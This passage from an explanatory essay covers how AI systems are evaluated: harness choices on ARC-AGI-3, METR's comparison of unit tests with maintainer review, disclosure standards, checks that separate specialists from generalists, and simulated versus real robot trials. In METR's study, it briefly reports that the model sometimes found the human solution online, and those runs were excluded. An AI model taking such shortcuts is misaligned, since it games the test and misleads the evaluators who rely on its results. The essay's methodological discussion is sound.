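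ARC Prize uses the two harnesses for different purposes. The Standard harness compares models on equal terms, and ARC Prize believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with this harness. The adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its provider designed for it. ARC Prize called the results a major milestone but did not claim that Astra is generally intelligent, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and lack the complexity of the real world. OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the benchmark's ceiling with a score of 99.9 per cent. It had argued in its July article that tests should use the same settings as its own products.

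OpenAI is right for a company that buys Astra, because the memory features come with the product. The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the practical progress between April and December 2025 came from harnesses such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A test without such harnesses would miss this kind of progress.

When the claim is about general ability, it matters who supplied the knowledge in the harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, rules out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that every customer can use, as long as testers report them and the cost. By this rule, the Duke harness counts as preparation for the test, but the two memory features are part of the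 system being tested.

The adapter also makes the comparison with people fairer, because it preserves what the model has seen and thought, and people kept their own memories from one move to the next. Its general memory features contain no solutions to the games. The 99.9 per cent is therefore good evidence that Astra can work out the rules of games like these. The lower score is still useful because it shows that Astra is much less reliable when it has to decide what to write down, as a parcel robot would when leaving notes for the next shift.

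ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where Astra could write and run code and used this to build maze solvers and planners for individual games. The human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize counts those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

No choice of harness can show what a model was trained on. Claude Opus 5, released after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public, scored 30.2 per cent on the benchmark in July, nearly four times the previous record. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports a much smaller improvement on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Training on puzzles similar to those in ARC-AGI-3 could explain these results, but they don't prove it.

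By late November 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72. Its results table doesn't list the harness, but the 99.95 per cent for GPT-6 matches the adapter result. The best models now score too close to 100 per cent for ARC-AGI-3 to rank them. The benchmark still separates them from weaker models, such as Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, which scored 81.7 per cent on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55 per cent on the games of ARC-AGI-3.

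### Code that passes its tests

A success check can leave out as much as an interface does. If a simulated dish is unbreakable, a check that looks only at where the dish ends up can't detect rough handling. When Artificial Analysis gave its simulated robot a breakable dish and told the models it was fragile, seven of them broke it at least once.

Most coding benchmarks check success with *unit tests*, short programs that run the new code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. Unit tests take few resources to run and are repeatable, but they don't check whether the documentation is adequate, whether other programmers can understand the code, or how hard it will be to maintain. On a real project, a *maintainer*, one of the people responsible for the code, reviews each change before adding it to the project, or *merging* it.

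METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared unit tests with human review in its *Research Update* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. METR installed the necessary software in advance, which is fair because a regular contributor would already have it. The model passed the original programmers' tests in 38 per cent of its runs. METR's researchers then read 15 of its solutions and judged none ready to merge.

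Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, and one didn't do its main job correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of the four, about a third of the time the original programmers had spent on a task. METR excluded several other runs in which the model had found the human solution online. The sample is small, METR's own staff did the reviewing, and both projects have unusually high standards.

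METR (2026) then ran a larger comparison with SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of 500 real programming problems. Four maintainers from three of its projects reviewed 296 solutions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. All but 31 of these solutions had passed the unit tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had already merged, without knowing which solutions were human and which were AI. They accepted only 68 per cent of the human solutions, so human review is an imperfect check too.

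METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68 per cent, so a model with 34 per cent of its solutions accepted would score 50. On this scale, the maintainers' scores were on average 24.2 points lower than the unit-test scores, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the solutions that pass the tests. The maintainers' reasons ranged from poor style to code that broke other parts of the project or failed to solve the problem.

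From older models to newer ones, the maintainers' scores also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the unit-test scores. METR treats this as weak evidence. When it counted only models that held the record when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

METR's results show that a score of 60 per cent on SWE-bench Verified doesn't mean that maintainers would accept 60 per cent of a model's solutions as they stand. METR doesn't conclude that the models can't write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and got no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after review. Better instructions might fix many of the faults, and newer models might do better.

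Like tau-bench's database check, unit tests can reject a good solution. OpenAI points out that programmers often write them to check one particular change. Such rejections were rare in METR's sample, where the maintainers reviewed failed solutions to 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid solution.

A builder can run unit tests on every attempt and have maintainers review a random sample. The builder can mix some accepted human work into that sample to measure how strict the reviewers are. For the parcel robot, the program can check that each parcel reached the right office, while the occupants say whether a sample of parcels arrived undamaged and were left somewhere sensible.

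### What a report should disclose

*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) notes that a harness for ARC-AGI-3 controls the model's memory, tools, planning and number of calls, and that the benchmark doesn't specify these choices. Two careful testers can therefore publish very different scores for the same model. A report should state at least the following:

- Inputs: what the system received at each step, how much cleaning or translation came first, and what a person doing the same task would see.
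- Tools: every program the system could use, including any controller that worked on its behalf, and whether anybody built or adjusted one for this test.
- Memory: what carried over between steps and between trials, who or what chose it, and when the harness dropped or summarised older material.
- Time: whether the world waited while the system was thinking, the limits on moves and reasoning, the reasoning setting, and the cost.
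- Instructions: the full wording of the goal, any hints and documents, and any practice. Artificial Analysis, for example, gave each model five practice runs at every robot task.
- Success check: the exact rule, what it ignores, how often human reviewers agree with it, and which trials it leaves out. Partial credit needs its own figure, since GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71 out of 100 on the robot test but completed only 61 of its 100 attempts. The number of tasks matters as well. In one comparison that IBTimes UK reports, Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Claude Fable 5.2's covered 113.

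## Telling a specialist from a generalist

A report with all these details shows readers what a test measured, but a specialist and a generalist can still earn the same score. A tester can tell them apart by changing the test and seeing how the scores change. The table lists five checks in the order to run them, starting with the one that takes the least effort.

| Check | What a bad result shows | What a good result shows |
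|---|---|---|
| 1. Run a deliberately simple program on the same test | The program scores about as well as the system, so the score is no evidence of general ability | The program scores far lower, so the system can do something this program can't |
| 2. Vary what the simulation held fixed | The score drops sharply, so the system probably depended on the fixed feature | The score holds, so the system doesn't need that feature |
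| 3. Change surface details that shouldn't matter | The score drops, so the system had tied its behaviour to appearances | The score holds, so those details don't mislead it |
| 4. Set new tasks with limited practice | The system needs as much practice as a beginner, so its skill doesn't carry over | It learns in a few trials, so some skill carries over to tasks of this kind |
| 5. Repeat the test in unlike environments | The system succeeds only where conditions resemble its training, so it is a specialist | It succeeds in most of them, which is the best evidence of general ability, though only over the range they cover |

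### A deliberately simple program

The simple program should be one that nobody would call intelligent. In the parcel simulation, it could head for the nearest gap in the wall at full speed. The Brute served this purpose for the Atari games, and the network without cameras did so for driving software.

Even a test designed to measure general intelligence needs this check. The Spanish project ANYNT set out to build a test that could place people, animals and machines on one scale. Insa Cabrera (2011), in *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, tried a prototype on 20 people from a university department and on Q-learning. Q-learning is a standard learning method that keeps a table of estimated values for each action in each situation and updates it after every reward.

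The player moves between linked cells, three to nine of them depending on the round. Two other figures, called Good and Evil, follow a repeating pattern of moves. The player gains a reward for landing in the same cell as Good and loses one for landing in the same cell as Evil, so the best approach is to work out the pattern and go where Good is about to be. People saw only neutral symbols, and the instructions didn't mention Good or Evil. Each person played seven rounds of 20 to 80 moves, and Q-learning played the same rounds separately.

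A player who moves at random scores about 0 per move on average, and the maximum is 1. People averaged 0.237 and Q-learning averaged 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.506). With so few people, this doesn't prove that the two were equally good. But Insa Cabrera assumed that people are far more intelligent than Q-learning, and the test had failed to separate them. He concluded that the test in its current state fails as a measure of universal intelligence.

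Several details favoured Q-learning. Insa Cabrera chose its two settings from 400 combinations, after trying each in 1,000 sessions on environments of this type. The program also received an exact record of who was in which cell, while people had to interpret coloured squares and said that the colours distracted them. Most participants understood how the exercises worked only about halfway through. The result is less surprising given that the experiment compared a well-prepared specialist with beginners, but such a specialist still shouldn't get the same mark as a person on a measure of general intelligence.

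Comparing a system with several simple programs is more informative than comparing it with one. In an environment with eight cells, Insa Cabrera ran four programs for 10,000 moves each. Random moves scored about 0. A program that stepped into Good's current cell whenever that cell was within reach scored about 0.5, Q-learning about 0.63, and a program that could see Good's and Evil's next moves about 0.83. A system that scores 0.5 in this environment may therefore have learned nothing about the pattern.

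### Making the task easier

Changing a fixed feature often makes the task harder as well, so a failure can be difficult to interpret. If the parcel robot fails once the engineers shut some doors, it may have been relying on open doorways, or it may have looked for a handle and been too clumsy to turn it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* avoids this problem by using altered Atari games that are easier than the originals, so added difficulty can't explain a lower score. The games' code is proprietary and couldn't be edited, so the researchers altered the console's memory during play.

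The clearest example is Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The computer's paddle moves up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height, and agents learned to use it. In one altered version, the computer's paddle stays still while the ball travels towards the agent. The ball is no harder to return, but the agents did worse.

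Looking inside the agent would not have revealed this. Researchers can map which parts of the picture influence a network's decisions, and for Pong these maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, so an observer would have assumed that the agent was following the ball.

In the user study that compared the two versions, about 130 people each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played an altered version for 15. People scored higher on the altered version in 13 of the games. The clearest exception was Ms. Pac-Man, which had a new maze. IMPALA, which held up best among the learning methods that work directly from the picture, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games.

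The researchers chose these 15 alterations partly because most agents did badly on them, so the figures don't mean that two thirds of all alterations would halve IMPALA's score. Over a wider set of about 30 alterations, IMPALA's average score stayed above that of expert human players, though every type of agent still lost a significant part of its score.

The parcel company's engineers could do something similar by removing the people from the simulated corridors. This should make deliveries easier, so if the robot does worse, it was probably using people as guides, perhaps by following them through doorways.

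Changes to surface details leave the task as hard as it was. In one altered version of Space Invaders, the player's shields are one or three pixels further to the right, which people often don't notice. The researchers also tested agents that receive a list of objects and their positions instead of the raw picture. Changes of colour hardly affected these agents, so a tester who changed only colours would have thought them robust, but most changes to how a game works still caused large drops in performance.

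A drop in performance after repainting is stronger evidence that a system is a specialist than a drop after a rule change, because even a capable system may need a few minutes to learn a new rule, while new paint gives it nothing to learn. The engineers must check that the detail they change is irrelevant to every task on their list.

### New tasks with limited practice

A robot that copes with altered deliveries may still be unable to do anything but deliver. The tester therefore gives it a different job, such as collecting empty cups, and limits how much it can practise. Without a limit, a delivery specialist can practise until it is a specialist in cups as well. Suppose two robots reach a success rate of 90 per cent, one after 10 trials and the other after 10,000. A tester who lets each robot practise until it stops improving will give them the same score. It is better to fix the number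 of trials in advance and record the score at several points.

*COMMAI*, by Baroni, Joulin and colleagues at Facebook (2017), requires any test of general AI to give the system a continuous stream of new tasks, with no separate training phase, and to measure how little data it needs to master each one. The paper distinguishes learning a new task from learning to recognise a new kind of object from a few examples, which is still the same task with new material.

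The sample tasks are tiny puzzles about strings of letters. In one, the learner gets a rule such as "C or D" and the string CCCC, and must say whether the string fits the rule. In another, it must produce a string that fits. The letters change each time, so memorising answers doesn't help. A learner that has mastered checking strings should learn to produce them much faster than one starting from nothing, and the difference in speed measures how much of the first skill carried over.

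In 2017 Baroni and colleagues guessed that no existing method could solve these puzzles without an astronomical number of examples. A current language model could probably solve most of them easily if they were written as ordinary text. But it has trained on far more text than any person could read, so a correct answer at the first attempt wouldn't prove that it learns efficiently.

Animal psychologists have long designed unfamiliar tasks for subjects that can't explain themselves. In one standard experiment, a rat looks for food in a maze with eight arms. A rat that keeps going back into arms it has already explored isn't using spatial memory, even if it eventually finds all the food. The experimenter therefore records how the rat searches as well as what it finds.

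*The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) applies this approach to a simulated arena with ramps, tunnels, transparent walls, movable boxes and balls that stand for food. The agent is a sphere with one camera, and it can only turn and move forwards or backwards. Each of the 300 tests targets a particular skill and is meant to rule out every other way of succeeding. Developers entering the competition may train their agents on any arrangement of the objects, but the organisers keep the tests secret until it ends. A single trained agent takes all the tests without retraining.

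In this kind of navigation test, practice on similar mazes is a flaw in the experiment, because the agent may succeed by remembering that type of maze. But most machine-learning tests draw the training and test mazes from the same source. A good score may then not carry over to other environments, as Xi and colleagues' results in the simulated shop showed.

A disadvantage of isolating each skill is that an agent may pass a test of memory and a test of pushing boxes but fail a task that needs both, unless the separability hypothesis holds for those skills. The arena also has no language and no people to ask for help.

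In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the AI researcher Andrew Ng proposes leaving the choice of tasks to human judges. A judge designs several days of work that an AI system or a skilled person could do through an ordinary computer with internet access. The work might begin with training as a call-centre operator and continue with real calls and regular feedback. The AI system passes if it does the job as well as a skilled human. The job stays secret until the test because Ng thinks developers tune their models to published tests, at least indirectly.

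This makes preparation much harder, but a system's result on one job is weak evidence of how it would do on others. Suppose judges draw ten jobs at random and the system passes all of them. A system that would pass only 74 per cent of such jobs still has a 5 per cent chance of doing that, so the true failure rate could still be about one in four. To rule out a failure rate above one in twenty with the same confidence, the system would have to pass about 60 jobs in a row, each lasting several days.

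### How much a second environment adds

Pooling existing tests takes less work than building new ones, and researchers have done this with video games. Baroni and colleagues objected that it produces a "ragtag collection of benchmarks" without a clear goal. You can't tell which abilities a system has from the number of games it wins, and much of the effort goes into strategies that suit one game. Even a hundred games can all fail to test the same ability. For example, if nothing in any of them moves until the player does, none of them tests whether the system can act in time.

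Baroni and colleagues' own puzzles also share omissions, because they all consist of strings. They made the puzzles closely related so that a learner could reuse what it had learned. Related tasks are right for measuring how much learning carries over, but only tests in dissimilar environments can show that every success so far depended on the same feature being absent.

A calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the parcel company considers 2,000 robots, of which 10 per cent are generalists and the rest specialists. Generalists pass any delivery test 90 per cent of the time. Specialists pass the first test, in the building with open doors, 50 per cent of the time. The robots that pass then take a second test, which could be one of two kinds. If the second test is independent, in a very different building with shut doors, only 5 per cent of specialists pass, regardless of how they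 did on the first. If it is in another building with open doors, it also omits shut doors, so 90 per cent of the specialists that passed the first test pass again.

| Stage | Generalists left | Specialists left | Chance that a remaining robot is a generalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 200 | 1,800 | 10% |
| After passing the first test | 180 | 900 | 17% |
| After also passing the independent test | 162 | 45 | 78% |
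| After also passing the test with the same omission | 162 | 810 | 17% |

The odds that a robot is a generalist start at 1 to 9. Each pass multiplies them by

pass rate of generalists / pass rate of specialists

where both rates refer to robots that have got this far. The first test multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, which gives 1 to 5. The independent test multiplies them by 0.9/0.05, or 18, which gives 18 to 5. The test with the same omission multiplies them by 0.9/0.9, or 1, so the company learns nothing from it about which kind of robot it has. If specialists that keep passing continue to match the generalists, twenty more buildings with open doors would add nothing either.

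Failing the independent test is also evidence that a robot is a specialist. Of the robots that passed the first test, 18 generalists and 855 specialists fail the independent one, so a robot that fails it has only a 2 per cent chance of being a generalist.

The company would have to estimate these rates. It can estimate how often specialists pass by building a few simple ones, as in the first check, and use people's results to estimate roughly how often a generalist would pass. The share of generalists at the start is the hardest to estimate, and it strongly affects the answer. If it is 1 per cent instead of 10, a robot that passes both the first test and the independent one has a 25 per cent chance of being a generalist.

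### Adding up every possible environment

These checks leave open how many environments are enough and how much each should count. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's answer is to include every environment that a computer could simulate. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, define the universal intelligence of a system π as

Υ(π) = sum over all environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

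Here V is the total reward the system can expect in environment μ, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces that environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. A 10-bit program gives a weight of about one thousandth, and a 30-bit program gives a weight of about one billionth.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. A system that follows this principle will tend to do well under their weights. The formula makes no assumption about how the system works internally, so in theory it applies to both a simple program and a person.

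Nobody can calculate the result, however, because no program can work out K for every environment. If one could, a programmer could write a second program that searches through the environments until it finds one whose K is over a million bits, then behaves exactly like it. Such an environment must exist, because only finitely many programs are a million bits or shorter. But the second program might be only a few thousand bits long, and since it produces the environment, the environment's K would be at most a few thousand bits. That contradicts K being over a million, so the first program can't exist.

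Testers can approximate K. Insa Cabrera roughly estimated it by compressing a description of Good and Evil's moves and measuring the length of the compressed text, though a much shorter program may exist. Legg and Hutter suggest a related measure by Leonid Levin that can be computed and also accounts for running time. A practical test would then use a large sample of environments instead of all of them.

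A second difficulty would remain even if K were computable. The length of a program depends on the programming language, which theorists call the *reference machine*. Suppose one language has a built-in command for chess, so that chess takes 5 bits and a certain maze takes 25. Another language has a command for the maze instead, so the maze takes 5 bits and chess takes 25. Chess then weighs about a million times as much as the maze in the first language, and the reverse is true in the second. If a chess-playing program and a maze-solving program each score nothing outside their own task, which one is rated more intelligent depends on the choice of language.

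The values of K for any two such languages can differ by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. That limit is enough for many mathematical purposes, but here a difference of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million, and no theorem determines which language is right. Legg and Hutter do allow a tester to measure program length given some background knowledge, such as the contents of Wikipedia, which would give more weight to environments that resemble the human world. Somebody then has to choose the background knowledge, much as the engineers have to choose which features of a building to model.

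Insa Cabrera suspected that weights of this kind were the main reason the 2011 test failed. Such weights make simple environments with simple patterns the most likely. He thought the test had practically no chance of generating an environment in which players cooperate, or in which the lessons of one exercise help with the next. People are good at both, but they could not show it in the test.

### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

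Under Legg and Hutter's formula, a program whose programmer had built in a solution for each of a million environments would score as high in them as one that worked the solutions out itself. In 2019 François Chollet, who later co-founded ARC Prize, proposed a measure that treats the two differently. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) quotes his definition of intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The definition takes into account prior knowledge, experience and how difficult it is to generalise.

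Leaving out some of the details, a system's efficiency on one task is

difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

and its intelligence is an average over the chosen tasks. Suppose two robots learn to collect signatures equally well. Both start with 10 units of relevant knowledge, but one gains 10 more units from practice and the other needs 990. The first has used 20 units in all and the second 1,000, so the first is 50 times as efficient, even though their final scores are the same. If the engineers had written those 990 units into the second robot as rules, its efficiency would be no higher, because built-in knowledge counts in the same way as practice.

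This is much closer to what a tester wants to know about a specialist, but prior knowledge and experience are hard to measure. Developers of commercial models rarely publish everything their models were trained on, and nobody can reliably work out how much of it is relevant to collecting signatures. ARC-AGI-3 deals with part of the problem by limiting the knowledge its games require and counting moves. Somebody also has to choose the scope of tasks that Chollet's measure covers.

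### Whether people are specialists too

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, think that generality is the wrong goal. They argue that people only seem general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, such as walking and recognising objects, and left them bad at much else. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player of all time, but ordinary computers play far better. Bats navigate by echo much better than people can.

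Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They consider the brain extremely general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

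Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the no free lunch theorem, which holds that no learning method is best for every problem. The theorem supports them less than they suggest, because it averages over all possible problems, most of which have no pattern to learn. The tasks people care about have a lot in common, including objects, space, causes and other people, so the theorem doesn't rule out a system that is good at all of them. Their better argument is that resources are limited, so a system that puts all its capacity into predicting how proteins fold should do that better than one that must also handle laundry.

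They propose replacing generality with *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, the capacity to learn to exceed people at anything people can do, and to learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast a system acquires new skills. This measure avoids an endless checklist of abilities, and it fits a definition of general ability that includes learning quickly. People aren't specialists under that definition, because their success doesn't depend on features peculiar to one environment. They can learn to work in an office, on a farm or at sea.

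A tester who measures speed of learning still has to choose what the system should learn. Goldfeder and colleagues limit their definition to tasks with "utility" but leave others to decide what that means. A robot might learn the layout of a new building in a minute and never learn to ask for a signature. If every new task were another building, the tester would record very fast learning and miss this failure. Adaptability is a better measure than the final score, but the tester must still measure it in different kinds of environments.

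### Predicting success from a profile of abilities

No tester can try every task, so it would help to predict success on new ones. One approach is to measure separate abilities, as psychologists do with people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) divides human intelligence into ten broad abilities and gives each a tenth of the total score. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but nothing for storing new long-term memories. Both models are now old, but their results illustrate how uneven the abilities behind an overall score can be.

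Legg and Hutter described a weakness of using human intelligence tests on machines. Such tests rely on the person being more than a collection of special-purpose methods for answering typical test questions. A computer could have one method for number sequences and another for patterns of shapes, and score respectably while being useless at everything else. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce this risk by specifying abilities instead of a fixed set of questions, so that testers can keep devising new ones. They don't offer their score as a direct prediction of which jobs AI could do.

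Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to predict results in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. (They are a different group from the one that compared simulated customers with people.) They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, including logical reasoning, knowledge of social science and understanding what other people think. One scale measures how unusual the question is, since a model may have memorised a common one. A language model then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, from 0 to 5 or more.

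A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it answers half the questions correctly. Suppose a model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question requires levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because its level on the second scale is only 2 and the question requires 4. Comparing the levels on each scale also explains the failure, which an average score can't do.

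Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each of 15 language models. Each program estimated the model's chance of answering a question correctly from the question's ratings and a measure of how easy the answer was to guess. The researchers scored these estimates by how often a question the model got right received a higher estimate than one it got wrong. Random estimates would score 0.5 and a perfect ordering 1.

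Predictions based on ratings of general demands had an average score of 0.84 on questions from familiar tasks. The score fell to 0.81 when Zhou and colleagues held out whole tasks, and to 0.75 when they held out whole benchmarks. A language model trained to predict success directly from the wording did equally well on familiar tasks, but scored only 0.79 on new tasks and did much worse on new benchmarks. The ratings therefore carried over better than patterns in the wording, but they too became less reliable on less familiar questions. The drop was largest for the models that reason step by step.

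The ratings also showed that benchmarks often don't test what their names suggest. A civil service examination meant to measure logical reasoning also depended considerably on several other abilities. Three benchmarks of reasoning about time covered only a narrow range of difficulty, so they couldn't show how a model's performance changes as the questions get harder.

A tester could use a profile to look for specialists, though Zhou and colleagues didn't try this. If a system keeps succeeding at tasks that should be too hard for it, given its profile, while failing easier ones, it may have had special practice at the hard ones. Such a profile would be of limited use for the parcel robot, because few of the study's 63 tasks involve acting in changing surroundings. Text questions can test whether a model knows how a door handle works, but the company would still have to test whether the robot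 can turn one.

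## Comparing simulated results with real ones

Sooner or later the parcel company has to put some robots in the real building. It can't afford many real trials, or it wouldn't need the simulation, so it runs a few and uses them to decide how far to trust the simulated ones. The check has four steps:

1. Pick several systems that differ in ability and in how they work, including at least one deliberate specialist.
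2. Sort the trips into easy and hard ones by features known beforehand, such as the number of doors on the way, and draw some of each.
3. Run every system on the same trips in the simulation and in the building, from the same starting conditions.
4. Compare the levels (how often each system succeeds), the rankings and the kinds of failure.

In the second step, picking the trips that went worst in the simulation would be a mistake, because chance would distort the result, as it probably did in one of the tau-bench comparisons with people. The company also has to weight the results to match the real mix of trips. A robot that completes 90 per cent of easy trips and 40 per cent of hard ones scores 65 per cent on an even mixture, but 80 per cent if only a fifth of the real trips are hard.

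### A worked example

Suppose the company tests five robots and gets these success rates.

| Robot | Simulation | Real building | Difference in points | Simulated rank | Real rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 52% | 28 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 74% | 60% | 14 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 70% | 49% | 21 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 61% | 50% | 11 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 55% | 31% | 24 | 5 | 5 |

Success rates are on average 19.6 points higher in the simulation than in the building. The differences range from 11 to 28 points, so the company can't simply subtract 19.6 from the next robot's score. A sixth robot that scores 75 per cent in the simulation might score anywhere from 47 to 64 per cent in the building, and could easily fall outside that range.

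The rankings agree better. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two orders are the same and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If d is the difference between a robot's two ranks and n is the number of robots, it is

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 0.8

This simulation is therefore better evidence of how the robots rank than of how well each one performs in the real world, but five robots are too few to prove much. They can finish in 120 different orders, and 8 of those give a correlation of 0.8 or more, so a simulation that ranked them at random would do this well about one time in fifteen. Much of the agreement also depends on Robot E, since the correlation among the other four is only 0.6.

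The real scores are uncertain too. If each score comes from 100 separate trips, chance alone would typically produce a difference of 7 points between A and B (the standard error), and B leads by only 8. The company can reject E with some confidence, but it has no good reason yet to prefer B to A.

### Robot arms and simulated tables

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) made this comparison with robot arms in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*. They built a set of simulated scenes, called SIMPLER, for policies that had learned from real robots, and compared simulated and real results for two kinds of robot over about 1,500 trials. They wanted only to tell developers which of two policies was better, so they didn't try to reproduce success rates exactly.

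They thought rank correlation was a poor measure of this, because swapping two nearly equal policies counts as much as swapping a good one and a bad one. They proposed the *mean maximum rank violation*. For each policy, a tester finds all the others that the simulation ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and takes the largest difference in real success rate between the policy and any of them, or zero if there are none. The measure is the average of these differences. In the parcel example, the differences are 8, 8, 1, 1 and 0 percentage points, so the average is 3.6 points, or 0.036.

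The table gives results for six policies on one of the robots. Its correlations are linear, so a value of 1 means that the real scores rise in a straight line with the predicted ones, even if all the predictions are too high.

| Basis of the prediction | Picking up a can | Moving one object near another | Opening and closing a drawer | Average correlation | Average rank violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
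| Error against recorded movements | 0.464 | 0.230 | 0.231 | 0.308 | 0.375 |
| Simulation with varied appearance | 0.960 | 0.887 | 0.486 | 0.778 | 0.143 |
| Simulation matched to real appearance | 0.976 | 0.855 | 0.942 | 0.924 | 0.056 |

The method in the first row is much like an open-loop driving test, and it predicted real success poorly. The method in the second row uses many scenes with randomised lighting, backgrounds and textures. The policies had already finished training, so they couldn't learn to ignore this variation. Some coped worse than others with strange-looking scenes, so the test partly measured tolerance for unusual visuals instead of skill with drawers.

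For the third row, Li and colleagues put photographs of the real rooms behind the simulated objects and copied real colours and textures onto the objects and the robot. Matching only some of these could be worse than matching none. In a smaller experiment with three policies and the drawer, matching the background and the drawer but not the robot's arm raised the rank violation from 0.087 to 0.142, while matching all three lowered it to 0.050. Changing the weight of the can or the friction of the drawer within plausible limits affected success rates moderately but did little harm to the rankings.

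Researchers used the simulation to predict one result before testing it on a real robot. In the simulation, a policy called Octo-Base never succeeded with the original colours on the robot's arm, but succeeded 29.3 per cent of the time with one of the corrected versions. Another policy, RT-1-X, was less sensitive to the arm's colours. The researchers then wrapped the real arm in gift paper, and Octo-Base's performance again suffered more than RT-1-X's. This is stronger evidence than a correlation calculated afterwards, because the real trial could have contradicted the prediction.

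SIMPLER covered only rigid objects and fixed cameras, and its composite pictures didn't reproduce shadows accurately. Three of the six policies in the table were the same system at different stages of training, one of them at the very beginning. A policy that has barely started training does badly both in simulation and in the real world, so, like robot E, it makes agreement between the two easier to achieve.

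### Testing robots in generated video

A learned simulator saves engineers from building each scene. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) tests one based on Veo, Google DeepMind's video generator. The team trained Veo further on recordings of robots to predict what four cameras would show after each movement of a two-armed robot. They then compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight policies on five tasks, such as putting a bar into a lunch bag.

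In familiar scenes, the simulator ranked the policies accurately, but the success rates it predicted were too low. The team also changed the scenes with an image editor and reproduced the changes in the laboratory. The simulator correctly predicted that the best policy would suffer least from an extra soft toy on the table, more from a coloured cloth, and most when it had to handle an unfamiliar object. The linear correlation across these conditions was 0.86 and the rank violation was 0.06. With unfamiliar objects, all the policies did so badly that it was hard to tell them apart, both in simulation and in the laboratory.

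The videos also helped to explain some failures. One policy, told to put a pink brush in a bowl, reached instead for a banana, a more familiar object. In another video, the robot closed a laptop that still had a pair of scissors on it. The team repeated the scene with real props, and the robot behaved the same way. Testers can search for dangerous behaviour of this kind more safely in a simulation than in a laboratory.

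The simulator made mistakes, especially when the robot touched small objects. In one video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. Each trial lasted only eight seconds, and the parcel robot might need that long just to reach its first door. All eight policies were also versions of one Google model, so the result doesn't show how well Veo would rank another company's robots.

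Two studies report even closer agreement. *MolmoSpaces* (2026), which describes the Allen Institute for AI's simulated rooms, compared simulated results with 752 real attempts to pick up objects and found a linear correlation of 0.96 and a rank correlation of 0.98. It had fewer real trials of opening and closing things, so those correlations were less certain. *RoboWorld* (2026) used a learned simulator to repeat the tests behind RoboArena, a public ranking of policies on real robots. The linear correlation across eight policies was 0.989, and agreement improved as the number of trials grew.

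*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 between simulated and real results for six policies, with 90 real sessions each, and a rank violation of 0.002. But its simulator received each policy's full sequence of actions and predicted the result. If those actions came from the real sessions, as the description suggests, the policies never responded to simulated images, and a new policy would have to run on a real robot before anyone could test it this way.

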